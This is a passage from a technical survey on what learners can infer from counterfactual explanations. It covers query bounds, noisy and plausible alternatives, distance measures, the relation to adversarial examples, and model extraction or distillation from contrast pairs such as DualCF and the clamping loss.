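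The lower bound holds because a learner can find an input's nearest alternative by searching outwards from that input. Suppose a learner can identify any rule in the class in $t$ rounds with nearest alternatives. A self-directed learner can run the same strategy without an oracle. For each input the strategy queries, it first predicts "no", making at most one mistake. It then goes through the other inputs in order of distance, predicting the label that the first one turned out to have. Its first wrong prediction is at a nearest alternative, so it makes at most two mistakes per round and $2t$ in total. If every self-directed learner makes at least $M$ mistakes on some rule in the class, then $t$ is at least $M/2$. The argument works for any distance, even one that changes after every query.

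A learner can make few mistakes and still have to examine many inputs. With 20 features and a rule that requires ten of them, the outward search may go through 616,666 inputs before its single mistake. Ben-David and Eiron (1998), in *Self-Directed Learning and Its Relation to the VC-Dimension...*, prove a general trade-off in which algorithms that ask fewer questions make more mistakes. Sample complexity with nearest alternatives also leaves out some of the work, since it doesn't count what the oracle does to find them. Someone who receives explanations that a bank has already computed does benefit from the savings in examples, but those savings may disappear for someone who has only labels and must search for the alternatives.

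The lower bound also shows how much the result for boxes depends on which inputs the oracle can return. Goldman and Sloan's learner makes only two mistakes on boxes when every point of a regular grid is available, but *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (Devulapalli and Hanneke, 2024) shows that boxes in $k$ dimensions force $2k$ mistakes on some other finite sets of points. If the oracle had to choose alternatives from such a set, the learner would therefore need at least $k$ queries. Two queries are enough only if the oracle can return the exact corner of the box, even if no real applicant is there.

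The VC dimension, the usual measure of how rich a concept class is, gives no upper bound on the number of queries. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination, and it determines roughly how many random examples a learner needs to get an approximately correct rule. Mansouri and colleagues cite Kuhlmann's *On Teaching and Learning Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (1999), which found that the VC dimension and self-directed complexity are incomparable. For any number $M$, there is a class with VC dimension 2 that forces $M$ self-directed mistakes. If a class forces 1,000, the learner needs at least 500 nearest alternatives, whatever the distance. A large VC dimension doesn't imply many queries either. Monotone monomials over 1,000 features have VC dimension 1,000, and one query identifies them. There is a guarantee only at VC dimension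 1, where for every finite class, some distance allows the learner to finish in two queries.

The lower bound from self-directed complexity can also be far below the number of queries a learner needs. A self-directed learner makes at most 240 mistakes on a decision list over 20 features whose decision changes at most twice along the list, so the lower bound is at most 120 queries. When Hamming distance determines the nearest alternative, the learner needs 262,143 queries.

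Mansouri and colleagues close a similar gap for rules that combine several monomials with OR, such as ($v_1$ AND $v_2$) OR ($v_3$ AND $v_4$). Under Hamming distance, asking about 0000 a second time may return 1100 again. So after each round they redefine the distance between two inputs as the share of surviving candidate rules that label them differently. Once the oracle has returned 1100, every surviving candidate accepts all inputs whose first two bits are 1, so those inputs are now as far from 0000 as possible. The nearest alternative is then 0011. The learner needs at most $s$ queries for a rule made of $s$ monomials. An applicant could do something similar by asking for a second suggestion that doesn't build on the first.

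### Explanation or code

Because the learner gets so much information from the choice of alternative, one could object that the oracle is just passing the answer in code. Suppose the oracle and the learner number all the candidate rules and all the inputs in advance. The oracle can then convey rule 37 by returning input 37. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) gives this kind of prior agreement as an example of a "coding trick".

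The general model allows a selection rule to be any function from queries and rules to inputs, and the second input doesn't even need to have a different label. Mansouri and colleagues prove that if the inputs form an infinite list, some selection rule lets a learner identify any rule from a listable class with a single query. For finite classes, their bound implies that a suitable selection rule would let a learner identify any decision list over 20 features in at most seven queries.

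They reply by considering only natural distances, ones not designed around the class of rules. Hamming distance's failures suggest that this restriction works. A code would convey parity rules and decision lists about as easily as monomials, but Hamming distance does well only on the monomials, where a small change in the input corresponds to the structure of the rule.

The reply is incomplete because nobody has defined "natural". The distance that guarantees two queries are enough at VC dimension 1 is built from the class, by placing inputs according to which candidates they single out, so it is closer to an agreed code than Hamming distance is.

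*On Batch Teaching with Sample Complexity Bounded by VCD* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2022) credits Goldman and Mathias with a more precise test. A teacher and learner pass if the learner still reaches the right rule after someone adds more correctly labelled examples. The numbering code fails because once someone adds input 12, the learner can't tell whether the message was 12 or 37. The monotone monomial passes. The learner can conclude that the rule requires every feature shared by all the "yes" examples, which for 0101 alone means $v_2$ and $v_4$. Any further "yes" example must also contain both features, so the conclusion stands.

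The 2022 paper argues that this test may be too strict. A student asked to prove a theorem from three premises may reasonably doubt a proof that uses only two, since the teacher presumably mentioned the third for a reason. It would be odd to call it cheating when people draw conclusions from what a teacher chose to include.

### Who knows the selection rule

In program synthesis from counterexamples, the earlier case of the program-writer and the checker, the learner can know the selection rule exactly. Suppose the correct program outputs "yes" for every whole number from some unknown $t$ upwards, and the first candidate always outputs "no". If the checker tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, and reports the first failure at 37, then $t$ is 37. If the checker can report any failure and reports 80, the program-writer learns only that $t$ is at most 80.

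Angluin's model, by contrast, assumes nothing about how counterexamples are selected. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule and receives a counterexample if the rule is wrong. The learner has to succeed whichever counterexample it receives. This protects it from mistaken beliefs about the selection, but it also means the learner gets no information from the fact that this counterexample was selected over others.

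A loan applicant is usually more like Angluin's learner than the program-writer. The applicant would need to know how widely each feature varies across the relevant population to use the distance that Wachter and colleagues suggest. Their search also starts from random points and can stop early, so even the bank may not be able to predict which alternative the search will return.

A lower bound for a learner who knows the selection rule perfectly also holds for one who knows it only roughly, so parity rules and decision lists remain hard to learn. The one-query and two-query results are not guaranteed to hold when the learner knows the rule only roughly. Mansouri and colleagues leave imperfect knowledge for future work, and Ravari and colleagues have since begun to study perturbed alternatives.

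Even if a learner knows only that the alternative is the nearest one, it can use that fact to label more data. Any point closer to the example than the alternative is must share the example's label, so a learner with a pool of unlabelled data can label all such points without asking and then train in the ordinary way.

### Choosing the contrast to help the learner

The oracle in this model does not select examples to help the learner. Research on teaching studies a teacher who knows the rule and does select them. The standard measure, the teaching dimension, is the number of examples the teacher needs to rule out every other candidate when the learner rejects only candidates that contradict the labels. Zilles and colleagues put it at $2^m$ for monomials that may require features to be absent. The number drops to 2 if the learner also assumes that the teacher chose the examples deliberately.

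Their illustration uses the inputs 0100 and 0111, both labelled "yes". They expect most people to guess $v_2$ AND NOT $v_1$, because a teacher would not have kept $v_1$ and $v_2$ constant unless they mattered. The oracle returned the same two inputs for that rule when the learner asked about 0000 and 1111. So for monomials the nearest alternatives are also what a good teacher would show, but for the bank with the guarantor a good teacher would show something quite different. Wang, Singla and Chen's *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* studies a setting in which the learner picks the query and a helpful teacher picks the contrast from a restricted set.

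The teacher can also name the difference that matters instead of showing a second input. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that sees a seahorse, calls it a mammal, and points to a horse it saw earlier as a similar animal. The teacher replies that the seahorse is a fish and that the distinguishing feature is that it lives in water. This feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses, not all fish from all mammals.

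The learning algorithm keeps a list of remembered animals, each with a set of conditions that a new animal must meet to get the same label. Every mistake adds one condition, either to an existing entry or to a new one. If the animals fall into $g$ groups, there are at most $g$ entries with at most $g$ conditions each, so the learner makes at most $g^2$ mistakes, no matter how many features there are. Dasgupta and colleagues also show that the algorithm can be forced to make at least $(g-1)(g-2)/2$ mistakes. In a demonstration with 101 animals, 21 features and seven classes, it made 14 mistakes.

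The guarantee covers any decision tree, with one group for each leaf. A decision list over 20 features is a tree with at most 21 leaves, so a learner given this kind of feedback makes at most 441 mistakes on rules that can take 262,143 queries to learn with nearest alternatives. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the learner may see many examples between mistakes. The feedback is also better suited to the task. If the learner confuses an applicant who fails the bank's hidden conditions with one who passes them, the teacher names a hidden condition on which they differ and ignores the guarantor. The teacher has to know how the rule divides up its inputs to do this, whereas software that searches for the nearest alternative needs only the classifier's output.

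## Alternatives that are not exactly the nearest

If the alternative is exactly the nearest, one pair is enough to recover a flat boundary. Real software usually returns an alternative that is only close to the nearest, and Ravari and colleagues work out how much such alternatives still help the learner. In their model, the oracle may return any input with the other label that lies within $f(r)$ of the true nearest alternative, where $r$ is the query's distance from the boundary. The learner knows $f$ but not the size or direction of any particular error.

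Because $f$ never decreases as $r$ grows, a query closer to the boundary gets an alternative at least as accurate. The learner can exploit this by asking again about whatever it has just received:

1. Query the centre of the input space. Ravari and colleagues take this space to be a ball of radius 0.5, so the boundary is at most 0.5 away.
2. Query the alternative that comes back, which is at most $f(0.5)$ from the boundary.
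3. Keep going, then draw a flat boundary through the last alternative, at right angles to the last step.

With $f(r) = r^2/4$, the distance collapses within a few queries:

| Query | Distance from the boundary, at most | Error in the boundary's tilt, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 7° |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.9° |
| 3 | 0.00098 | 0.014° |
| 4 | 0.00000024 | 0.0000034° |

The tilt improves because a sideways error of $f(r)$ on a step of length $r$ turns the step by an angle whose tangent is $f(r)/r$. Here that ratio is $r/4$, so it shrinks with the distance. Ravari and colleagues show that the learner then mislabels at most a fraction $2^k f(r)/r$ of all inputs, where $k$ is the number of variables. The distance falls so fast that the factor $2^k$ adds few queries. Three queries guarantee an error below 1% with two variables, and five do so with twenty.

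Each query lies on the other side of the boundary from the one before, so a bank that explains only its refusals would stop the procedure at the first approved applicant.

The next table compares the number of queries needed to mislabel at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

| Boundary | Labels only | Alternatives with error $r^2/4$ | Exactly nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | order $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 1 |
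| Flat, through the centre | order $k\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Flat, anywhere | at least order $(1/\varepsilon)^{(k-1)/(k+1)}$ | at most order $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log k$ | 1 |

A learner who knows that the boundary passes through the centre still needs only one query, because it can query a point extremely close to the centre, where the error is negligible. A boundary that could be anywhere is much harder to find with labels alone. It may cut off only a small cap at the edge of the ball, and the learner would have to query a point inside that cap to detect it, whereas an alternative shows the learner where the cap is.

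Learners can't always choose their queries. If the inputs arrive at random and the boundary passes through the centre, the learner can use the pair whose members are closest together. For $f(r) = r^2/4$, it needs at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ pairs, regardless of the number of variables $k$, whereas the standard bounds on the number of labels grow in proportion to $k$.

Ravari and colleagues also study random errors, where only the average error has to stay within $f(r)$. Suppose $f(r) = r^2/4$, the threshold is at 0.5 and the learner queries 0. The average error may then be as large as 0.0625, so the oracle could return exactly 0.5 seven times out of eight and 1 the eighth time. The learner still needs order $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries on average to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. But if the number of queries is fixed in advance, it needs order $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$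 of them to bring the average error for a threshold below $\varepsilon$, because the rare bad answers dominate the average. Repeating queries and comparing the answers helps. The learner can tell when it has reached the target accuracy for a threshold, but not for a flat boundary in several variables.

### Errors that stay in proportion

These results depend on the error shrinking faster than the distance. Suppose instead that $f(r) = r/4$, so the alternative can always be off by a quarter of the distance to the boundary.

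A threshold is still fairly easy to find. If the learner queries the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 1 and receives 1 as the alternative, the threshold must lie between 0.9 and 1, since any lower value would make the error too large. In the worst case, each query cuts the interval to a tenth of its length, while a label alone halves it. Locating the threshold to within a millionth takes six queries, compared with 19 for labels alone and three when the error is $r^2/4$.

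The loss is more serious in several dimensions, because the ratio $f(r)/r$ stays at 1/4 however close the learner gets, so the tilt it infers from a pair can always be 14° off. The learner can still reach points very near the boundary by querying repeatedly, and it can fit a plane through $k$ such points if they are well spread. But each point takes order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries, so the total is about what a learner with labels would need after seeing one example of each class.

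An error of fixed size is worse still, because it tilts the estimated boundary more when the query is closer. The search by Wachter and colleagues, for example, stops at a tolerance that doesn't tighten for queries near the boundary. If the alternative can be off by 0.01 sideways, the tilt error is at most 1.1° for a query 0.5 from the boundary, but it can reach 45° for a query 0.01 away. A learner facing such errors should estimate the boundary's direction from distant queries and use close ones only to fix its position.

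The effect on the inferred boundary also depends on the kind of error. DeepFool overshoots by 2% of the distance to the boundary, but when the boundary is flat, the overshoot is in the correct direction, so it shifts the inferred boundary slightly without tilting it.

### Which distance

So far "nearest" has meant nearest in a straight line. The bank that grants loans when $3x + 4y \geq 10$ would give the refused applicant at (0, 0) different alternatives under other measures:

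| What the software minimises | Alternative to (0, 0) |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Sum of the absolute changes (the L1 distance) | (0, 2.5) |
| The same sum, with savings counted double | (3.33, 0) |
| Largest single change | (1.43, 1.43) |
| Number of features changed | (0, 2.5), (3.33, 0), (0, 100) and many others |

Minimizing the L1 distance changes only one feature because the points at a given L1 distance from the applicant form a diamond, and each corner differs from the applicant in just one feature. As the diamond grows, a corner reaches the boundary first. "Save 2.5 more" is easier to read than an explanation that changes two features, but it doesn't show the 3-to-4 ratio between the weights.

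The learner can recover that ratio with a second query. From (1, 0), the L1 alternative is (1, 1.75), and the line through (0, 2.5) and (1, 1.75) is the bank's boundary. With fifty variables, the learner needs fifty pairs under L1 distance, compared with one under straight-line distance.

L1 alternatives can also be unstable. If the rule were $4x + 4y \geq 10$, a whole edge of the diamond would touch the boundary, making (0, 2.5), (2.5, 0) and every point between them equally near. If the two weights were almost equal, a small change in them after retraining could switch the advice from all savings to all income, while the straight-line alternative would barely move.

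The last row of the table shows why counting changed features isn't enough to locate a boundary. An alternative with savings of 100 changes only one feature, but it lies far inside the approved region. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates methods that minimise the number of changed features from methods that minimise a distance, and shows that they can give different explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists many other distances, including some designed for graphs, images and time series. It reports that the choice of distance significantly affects the results.

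### Sparse, plausible and diverse alternatives

If a search returns an alternative that is close to the nearest one but not exactly it, that alternative may include changes that have no effect. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes two alternatives for a loan applicant that are identical except that one also changes the applicant's gender. The model ignores gender, but an applicant who sees only the alternative with the gender change will think gender mattered.

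One remedy is to make the alternative sparse, so that few features differ from the query. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, do this as a clean-up step in their program DiCE. After the main search, DiCE restores the original values of numerical features that changed only a little, one by one, for as long as the decision stays changed. Suppose the search has returned (0.3, 2.6), which scores 11.3. Restoring the income gives (0, 2.6), which scores 10.4 and still gets the loan. The clean-up has then removed the evidence that income counts towards the decision, although it does.

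Another common requirement is plausibility. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) note in *CEL*, a benchmark of 14 methods, that only minimising the change often gives unrealistic results, such as a combination of features that no applicant has. Some methods estimate how common each kind of applicant is and favour alternatives in well-populated regions. Others pull the alternative towards a typical member of the desired class.

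*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a third approach, C-CHVAE, which uses a pair of neural networks trained on real data. One network compresses an applicant into a short code, and the other turns codes back into applicants. The program tries codes further and further from the original until one decodes into an applicant with a different decision. The result is near the original in the space of codes, but not necessarily in income and savings.

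Giving only plausible alternatives can prevent a learner from recovering the weights. Suppose the bank's real applicants always have savings equal to half their income, so that plausible inputs lie on the line $y = x/2$. The plausible alternative to (0, 0) is then (2, 1), which is only slightly further away than the nearest alternative, (1.2, 1.6). But the direction from (0, 0) to (2, 1) comes from the data rather than the weights, and a learner who took it for the direction of the weights would tilt the boundary by 27°. More queries don't help, because every refused applicant on the line gets the same alternative. The learner can still predict the decision for every real applicant, so its fidelity on real cases is perfect. Kuhl and colleagues have tested whether people learn more easily from the closest alternatives or from plausible ones.

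Plausible alternatives can also be hard to find. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) compared DiCE with FACE, a method that moves towards its alternative through regions containing real data. On records of credit card defaults, FACE found an alternative in only 45% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. DiCE almost always found one, but for a simple linear model its alternatives were on average about six times as far away as FACE's. This comparison somewhat favours FACE, because its average covers only the cases in which it found an alternative.

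DiCE's main purpose is to return several different alternatives, in the hope that a person can act on at least one. For $n$ alternatives $c_1,\dots,c_n$ to a query $x$, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{loss}(c_i) + \frac{\lambda_1}{n}\sum_i d(c_i,x) - \lambda_2 \det K, \qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

The first two terms penalise a wrong decision and distance from the query, as in the search by Wachter and colleagues, and the third rewards variety. For two alternatives a distance $d$ apart, the determinant is $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if $d = 1$. It never exceeds 1, so pushing the alternatives very far apart adds little.

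Variety reduces closeness, and Mothilal and colleagues found that DiCE's alternatives were further from the query than those of versions without the third term. For a learner, though, variety could be worth the extra distance, because the single-feature alternatives (0, 2.5) and (3.33, 0) together determine the bank's whole boundary.

DiCE's loss reaches zero only once the model gives the desired decision a probability of about 73%, so minimizing it favors alternatives past the 50% boundary rather than exactly on it.

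Mothilal and colleagues tested how well a very simple program could learn the boundary near a query from a handful of alternatives. The program gives each new input the label of the closest example it has seen. They compared it with LIME, which fits a linear model to 5,000 sampled points around the query. On census income data, with four alternatives, the program scored 0.44 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses, while LIME scored 0.19. But alternatives from the versions without the variety term did about as well as DiCE's in most comparisons, so variety itself seems to have added little.

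This kind of student also gains little from the exact nearest alternative. It puts the boundary halfway between two examples, so after a refusal at (0, 0) it would learn best from an alternative at (2.4, 3.2), twice as far away as the nearest one.

### Near by whose standards

A program can use any distance that its designer specifies, but people have their own sense of which alternatives are close. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether the standard measures match people's preferences. In a pilot study, 20 people each looked at 20 refused loan applications and chose the more acceptable of two alternatives for each. The usual measure divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and adds up the results. Participants preferred the alternative that was closer by this measure 63.81%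 of the time and the one with fewer changed features about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers had also tried weighting the features by how hard they thought each was to change. This did worse than guessing, at 36.29%, and participants' comments suggested that they judged the difficulty differently. One participant would rather move from the private to the public sector than ask for a smaller loan, though the researchers had weighted the smaller loan as the easier change.

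In the main study, 41 people first made 25 choices, which Choudhury and colleagues used to estimate each person's weights. In a second session, participants preferred the alternative that was closer by their own weights to one that was closer by the unweighted measure 80.2% of the time. Many also had limits that no weighting captures. One participant refused any target credit score above 780, because getting there would take years of on-time payments.

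In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactual explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and understandability. The ratings correlated only weakly with seven standard measures, including closeness and sparsity, and the pattern varied between datasets. With at most 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so it doesn't rule out modest ones.

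Neither study measured learning, and an alternative that is unacceptable as advice can still show exactly where the boundary lies. But the studies show that a person who assumes "nearest" means "easiest for me" will often be wrong about the rule used to select the alternative.

Some changes are too small for people to notice. Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026), in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, describe each feature with everyday words, such as "low", "medium" and "high", and count a change as perceptible only if the description changes. When they applied DiCE to a model that predicts flight delays, only 30.8% of its alternatives consisted entirely of perceptible changes, and nearly all the rest mixed perceptible changes with imperceptible ones. A learner who sees such a mixture may attribute the new decision to the perceptible changes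 alone, when it also depended on the imperceptible ones. A variant that measures distance using the descriptions made every change perceptible by design, but it tended to change different features from DiCE, even for the same model.

### When the nearest alternative is invisible

In images, all the changes may be too small to see. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1, a step of length 1 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.0026, which is less than the gap between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary 256-level image file. Such a step can change a classifier's label. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong.

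The second image may be exactly the nearest alternative to the first. A program that reads the pixel values can then work out a point on the boundary, the boundary's tilt at that point, and an empty ball around the first image. But a person sees the same picture twice with two different labels, and learns only that the boundary is surprisingly close.

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are computed in nearly the same way. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that, when a model is approximately linear around the input, the search by Wachter and colleagues and the DeepFool attack reach the same point under matching settings. Requiring plausibility doesn't separate explanations from attacks either. Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove that C-CHVAE solves the same problem as an attack designed to produce natural-looking adversarial examples, if both use the same networks and may change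 every feature.

Researchers disagree about what distinguishes a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but thought that adversarial attacks used unsuitable distances and produced images that could not occur in reality. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both points. Changing one pixel is as sparse as a change can be and often fools a classifier, but it explains nothing. Some adversarial images also still work when printed and photographed. Browne and Swift argue that the two notions are formally identical and that the difference lies in what the features mean to people. "Your income was too low" is an explanation because people understand income, whereas the redness of one pixel means nothing to them.

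*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, argues that "counterfactual explanation" and "adversarial example" are not interchangeable terms because the aims differ. An attacker wants a change that nobody notices, while an explainer wants one that is simple, realistic and possible to act on. Freiesleben replies that an alternative can't be defined by the aims of the person using it, and that an attacker may also want realistic changes.

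According to Freiesleben, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that never made mistakes would have no adversarial examples, but an image of a 3 would still have a nearest alternative, perhaps one that looks like a 9. Freiesleben adds a less important difference, that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

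On this view, searches for a nearby image with a different label tend to produce adversarial examples because real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the classes are far apart within it. A small change that flips the label therefore usually produces an image unlike the training data, where the model is unreliable.

The two distinctions matter to different learners. An auditor wants to learn the model's errors too, so misclassification is no problem. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets. The change is easy to understand, so it isn't an attack by Browne and Swift's test, and the auditor learns something important about the bank's model from it. A trainee loan officer would learn something false from the same example. With images, a human auditor may also struggle to see what changed.

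A distance measure closer to human perception may help with that. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) evaluates its images with several measures, including LPIPS, which matches people's sense of similarity better than pixel differences do. However, its method finds the closest reference image using straight-line distance, which worked slightly better.

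## Training one model to copy another from contrast pairs

Engineers often train a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher, because the small one is cheaper to run. They call this distillation. Model reconstruction does the same without the cooperation of the teacher's owner, so the student learns only from what the teacher returns to ordinary users. Experimenters can use either method to measure how much contrast pairs help a standard learning program, by training the same student once on the pairs and once on ordinary labelled inputs and comparing the fidelity of the results.

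These students have less information than the learners that Mansouri and colleagues studied, which had the selection rule and eliminated every candidate that conflicted with it. A neural network adjusts its weights to fit the examples, so unless someone builds the selection rule into the training, an alternative is just one more labelled point.

The measurement also matters to the bank. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) describes a disagreement over whether counterfactual explanations expose a model. Wachter and colleagues thought someone could receive an explanation without learning the model's internal logic, since each covers only a few of the facts behind a single decision. Others replied that many explanations together might reveal a lot.

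### The halfway boundary

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used the simplest method. They put the queries and the alternatives into one training set, each with its own label, and trained the student on the whole set. Wang and colleagues later compared this method with training on the labelled queries alone, using two synthetic datasets and three real ones (two about credit and one about Boston house prices). Students also trained on the alternatives agreed with the teacher more often. But any second labelled example would provide some of that advantage.

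The method also suffers from the boundary shift described earlier, which put the student's boundary at a score of 5 when the bank's threshold was 10. Wang and colleagues point out that this makes the student unstable as well as wrong. Its boundary depends on which applicants the experimenter picks. For example, an applicant at (0.9, 1.2) has the same nearest alternative as the one at (0, 0) but a score of 7.5, so using that applicant instead would put the halfway boundary at 8.75. With enough queries, some applicants fall close to the real boundary and keep the student's boundary near it, but the alternatives were supposed to reduce the number of queries needed.

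Their remedy, DualCF, requests a second alternative, this time for the first alternative, and trains the student on both. Suppose the bank's software always goes 0.1 past the boundary. It returns (1.26, 1.68) for the applicant at (0, 0), and (1.14, 1.52) when given (1.26, 1.68). The two returned points score 10.5 and 9.5, so a student that puts its threshold halfway between them gets exactly 10. For a linear classifier, one such pair is enough to recover the whole boundary. The size of the overshoot doesn't need to be known, as long as it is the same in both directions.

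With few queries, students trained with DualCF agreed with the teacher more than those trained with other methods, and their agreement varied less from run to run. These differences shrank as the number of queries grew. Part of DualCF's advantage may come from extra requests, since it uses two alternatives for each starting input.

Some of the smaller experiments fit the geometry well:

- With few queries on the real datasets, alternatives chosen by straight-line distance gave better agreement than those chosen by L1 distance, which reveal less about the boundary's tilt. On the two-dimensional synthetic data, the choice hardly mattered.
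- Requiring the alternative to reach a probability of 90% instead of 60% made little difference. Training pushes a neural network towards confidence on every training example, so its probability climbs steeply near the boundary, and a point at 90% is still close to it.

DualCF needs explanations for approved applicants as well as refused ones. If a bank explains only its refusals, the boundary is harder to recover, even when it is flat. Dissanayake and Dutta show that if the bank refuses a share $v$ of all possible applications, $n$ random queries are enough to recover a flat boundary with probability $1-(1-v)^n$. With $v = 30\%$, five queries succeed 83% of the time. If the bank explained both kinds of decision, one query would always be enough. This calculation assumes that the learner uses the fact that each explanation gives the nearest alternative with the opposite decision, which ordinary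 training does not use.

### A loss that stops at the boundary

Dissanayake and Dutta kept the one-sided explanations but changed how the student learns from them. The student outputs a probability $q$ that the decision is "grant", and training adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly $q$ fits the example. For an ordinary granted application, the loss is $-\log q$. This never quite reaches zero, so training keeps raising $q$ for granted points. When such a point is actually on the boundary, raising $q$ there moves the student's boundary away from it, towards the refused applicants.

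For alternatives, they replace this with a "clamping" loss. In its usual setting it is

$$\ell(q)=\begin{cases}-\tfrac12\log q-\tfrac12\log(1-q)-\log 2 & \text{if } q<0.5\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } q\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

| Student's probability at the alternative | Ordinary loss | Clamping loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 |

The penalty drops to zero once the alternative reaches the student's boundary. The ordinary loss on the refused applicants still pushes the boundary away from them until it meets the alternatives.

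Dissanayake and Dutta found that the student did worse when trained to give a probability of exactly 0.5 at every alternative, because real alternatives often lie some way inside the approved region and the student then bends its boundary to pass through them.

They compared the two losses on four datasets, using 400 queries and averaging over 100 runs. The student had the same architecture as the teacher. Fidelity was as follows:

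| Dataset | Real cases, ordinary loss | Real cases, clamping loss | Random inputs, ordinary loss | Random inputs, clamping loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (census) | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Credit card default | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

On the credit card data, the share of real cases where the student disagreed with the teacher fell from 11% to 1%. Results were similar when the student had an extra layer.

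This is an unusually clean test of whether a learner can use the extra information in a pair. Both students were trained on the same queries and alternatives, so neither the number of examples nor the mix of labels can explain the difference. They differed only in that one student's loss accounted for the alternatives being near the boundary. Clamping doesn't use the right angle between the pair and the boundary, or the empty ball around the query, so these fidelities are better read as a lower bound on what the pairs reveal.

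Dissanayake and Dutta also give a reason to expect that a student that matches its teacher at the alternatives will stay close to it between them. Suppose the two models' outputs match at every alternative, every point on the teacher's boundary is within $\delta$ of an alternative, and the student's and teacher's outputs change by at most $\gamma_s$ and $\gamma_t$ per unit of distance. Then the outputs differ by at most $(\gamma_s+\gamma_t)\delta$ anywhere on the teacher's boundary. With $\gamma_s = \gamma_t = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the student's probability stays between 0.3 and 0.7 wherever the teacher's is 0.5. In their experiments, teachers whose output changed more slowly were easier to copy.

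An alternative need not be the nearest possible input to be useful to this kind of student. On the HELOC data with 200 queries, clamping gave 96% fidelity on real cases, both when alternatives were chosen by straight-line distance and when each alternative was the most similar real applicant whom the teacher approved. But some methods of making alternatives plausible lower fidelity a lot, as C-CHVAE did, to 82%.

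### The information in an uncertain example

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, applied the idea to language models and gave two mathematical arguments for why it should work. The first is about logistic models, in which the probability of "yes" is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}$$

and the student has to estimate the weights $w$ (one of which serves as the threshold). Fisher information measures how much an observation narrows down unknown quantities like these. A single labelled input $x$ contributes

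$$p(1-p)\,xx^{\top}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 on the boundary, where $p$ is 50%. It falls to 0.09 where the teacher is 90% sure and about 0.01 where it is 99% sure. Other things equal, one input on the boundary counts as much as about 25 inputs where the teacher is 99% sure. Hamman and colleagues conclude that replacing half of a student's ordinary inputs with alternatives reduces the expected squared error in $w$.

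"Other things equal" here means that the alternatives and the ordinary inputs have the same second moments, the averages of $xx^{\top}$. They would then also have the same average of $(w\cdot x)^2$. This can't be true if the alternatives are on the boundary, where $w\cdot x=0$. Their average is then zero, while the average over inputs that the teacher is sure about is large.

The contradiction matters because $w$ determines how steeply the probability rises across the boundary as well as where the boundary is. Doubling $w$ makes the rise steeper without moving the boundary. The probability on the boundary is 50% whatever the steepness, so labels from there give no information about steepness, however many there are. The most informative inputs for estimating steepness are those where the teacher assigns about 92% probability to one label.

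A case with one variable shows that the theorem's conclusion can fail. Let the log-odds be $b+sx$, with true values $b=0$ and $s=10$, so that the boundary is at $x=0$. The standard large-sample formula gives these error variances for 100 labelled examples:

| Examples | Variance of $b$ | Variance of $s$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at $x=-0.4$ and 50 at $x=0.4$ | 0.57 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 25 at $-0.4$, 25 at $0.4$ and 50 on the boundary | 0.07 | 7.1 | 7.2 |

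The total error rises when it should fall, but the error in $b$, which is what moves the boundary here, drops to about an eighth of its former value. An auditor who cares only about fidelity needs the boundary but not the steepness, so a narrower version of the argument still holds. The premise about second moments is also more reasonable in directions along the boundary, since a nearest alternative differs from its query only perpendicular to the boundary.

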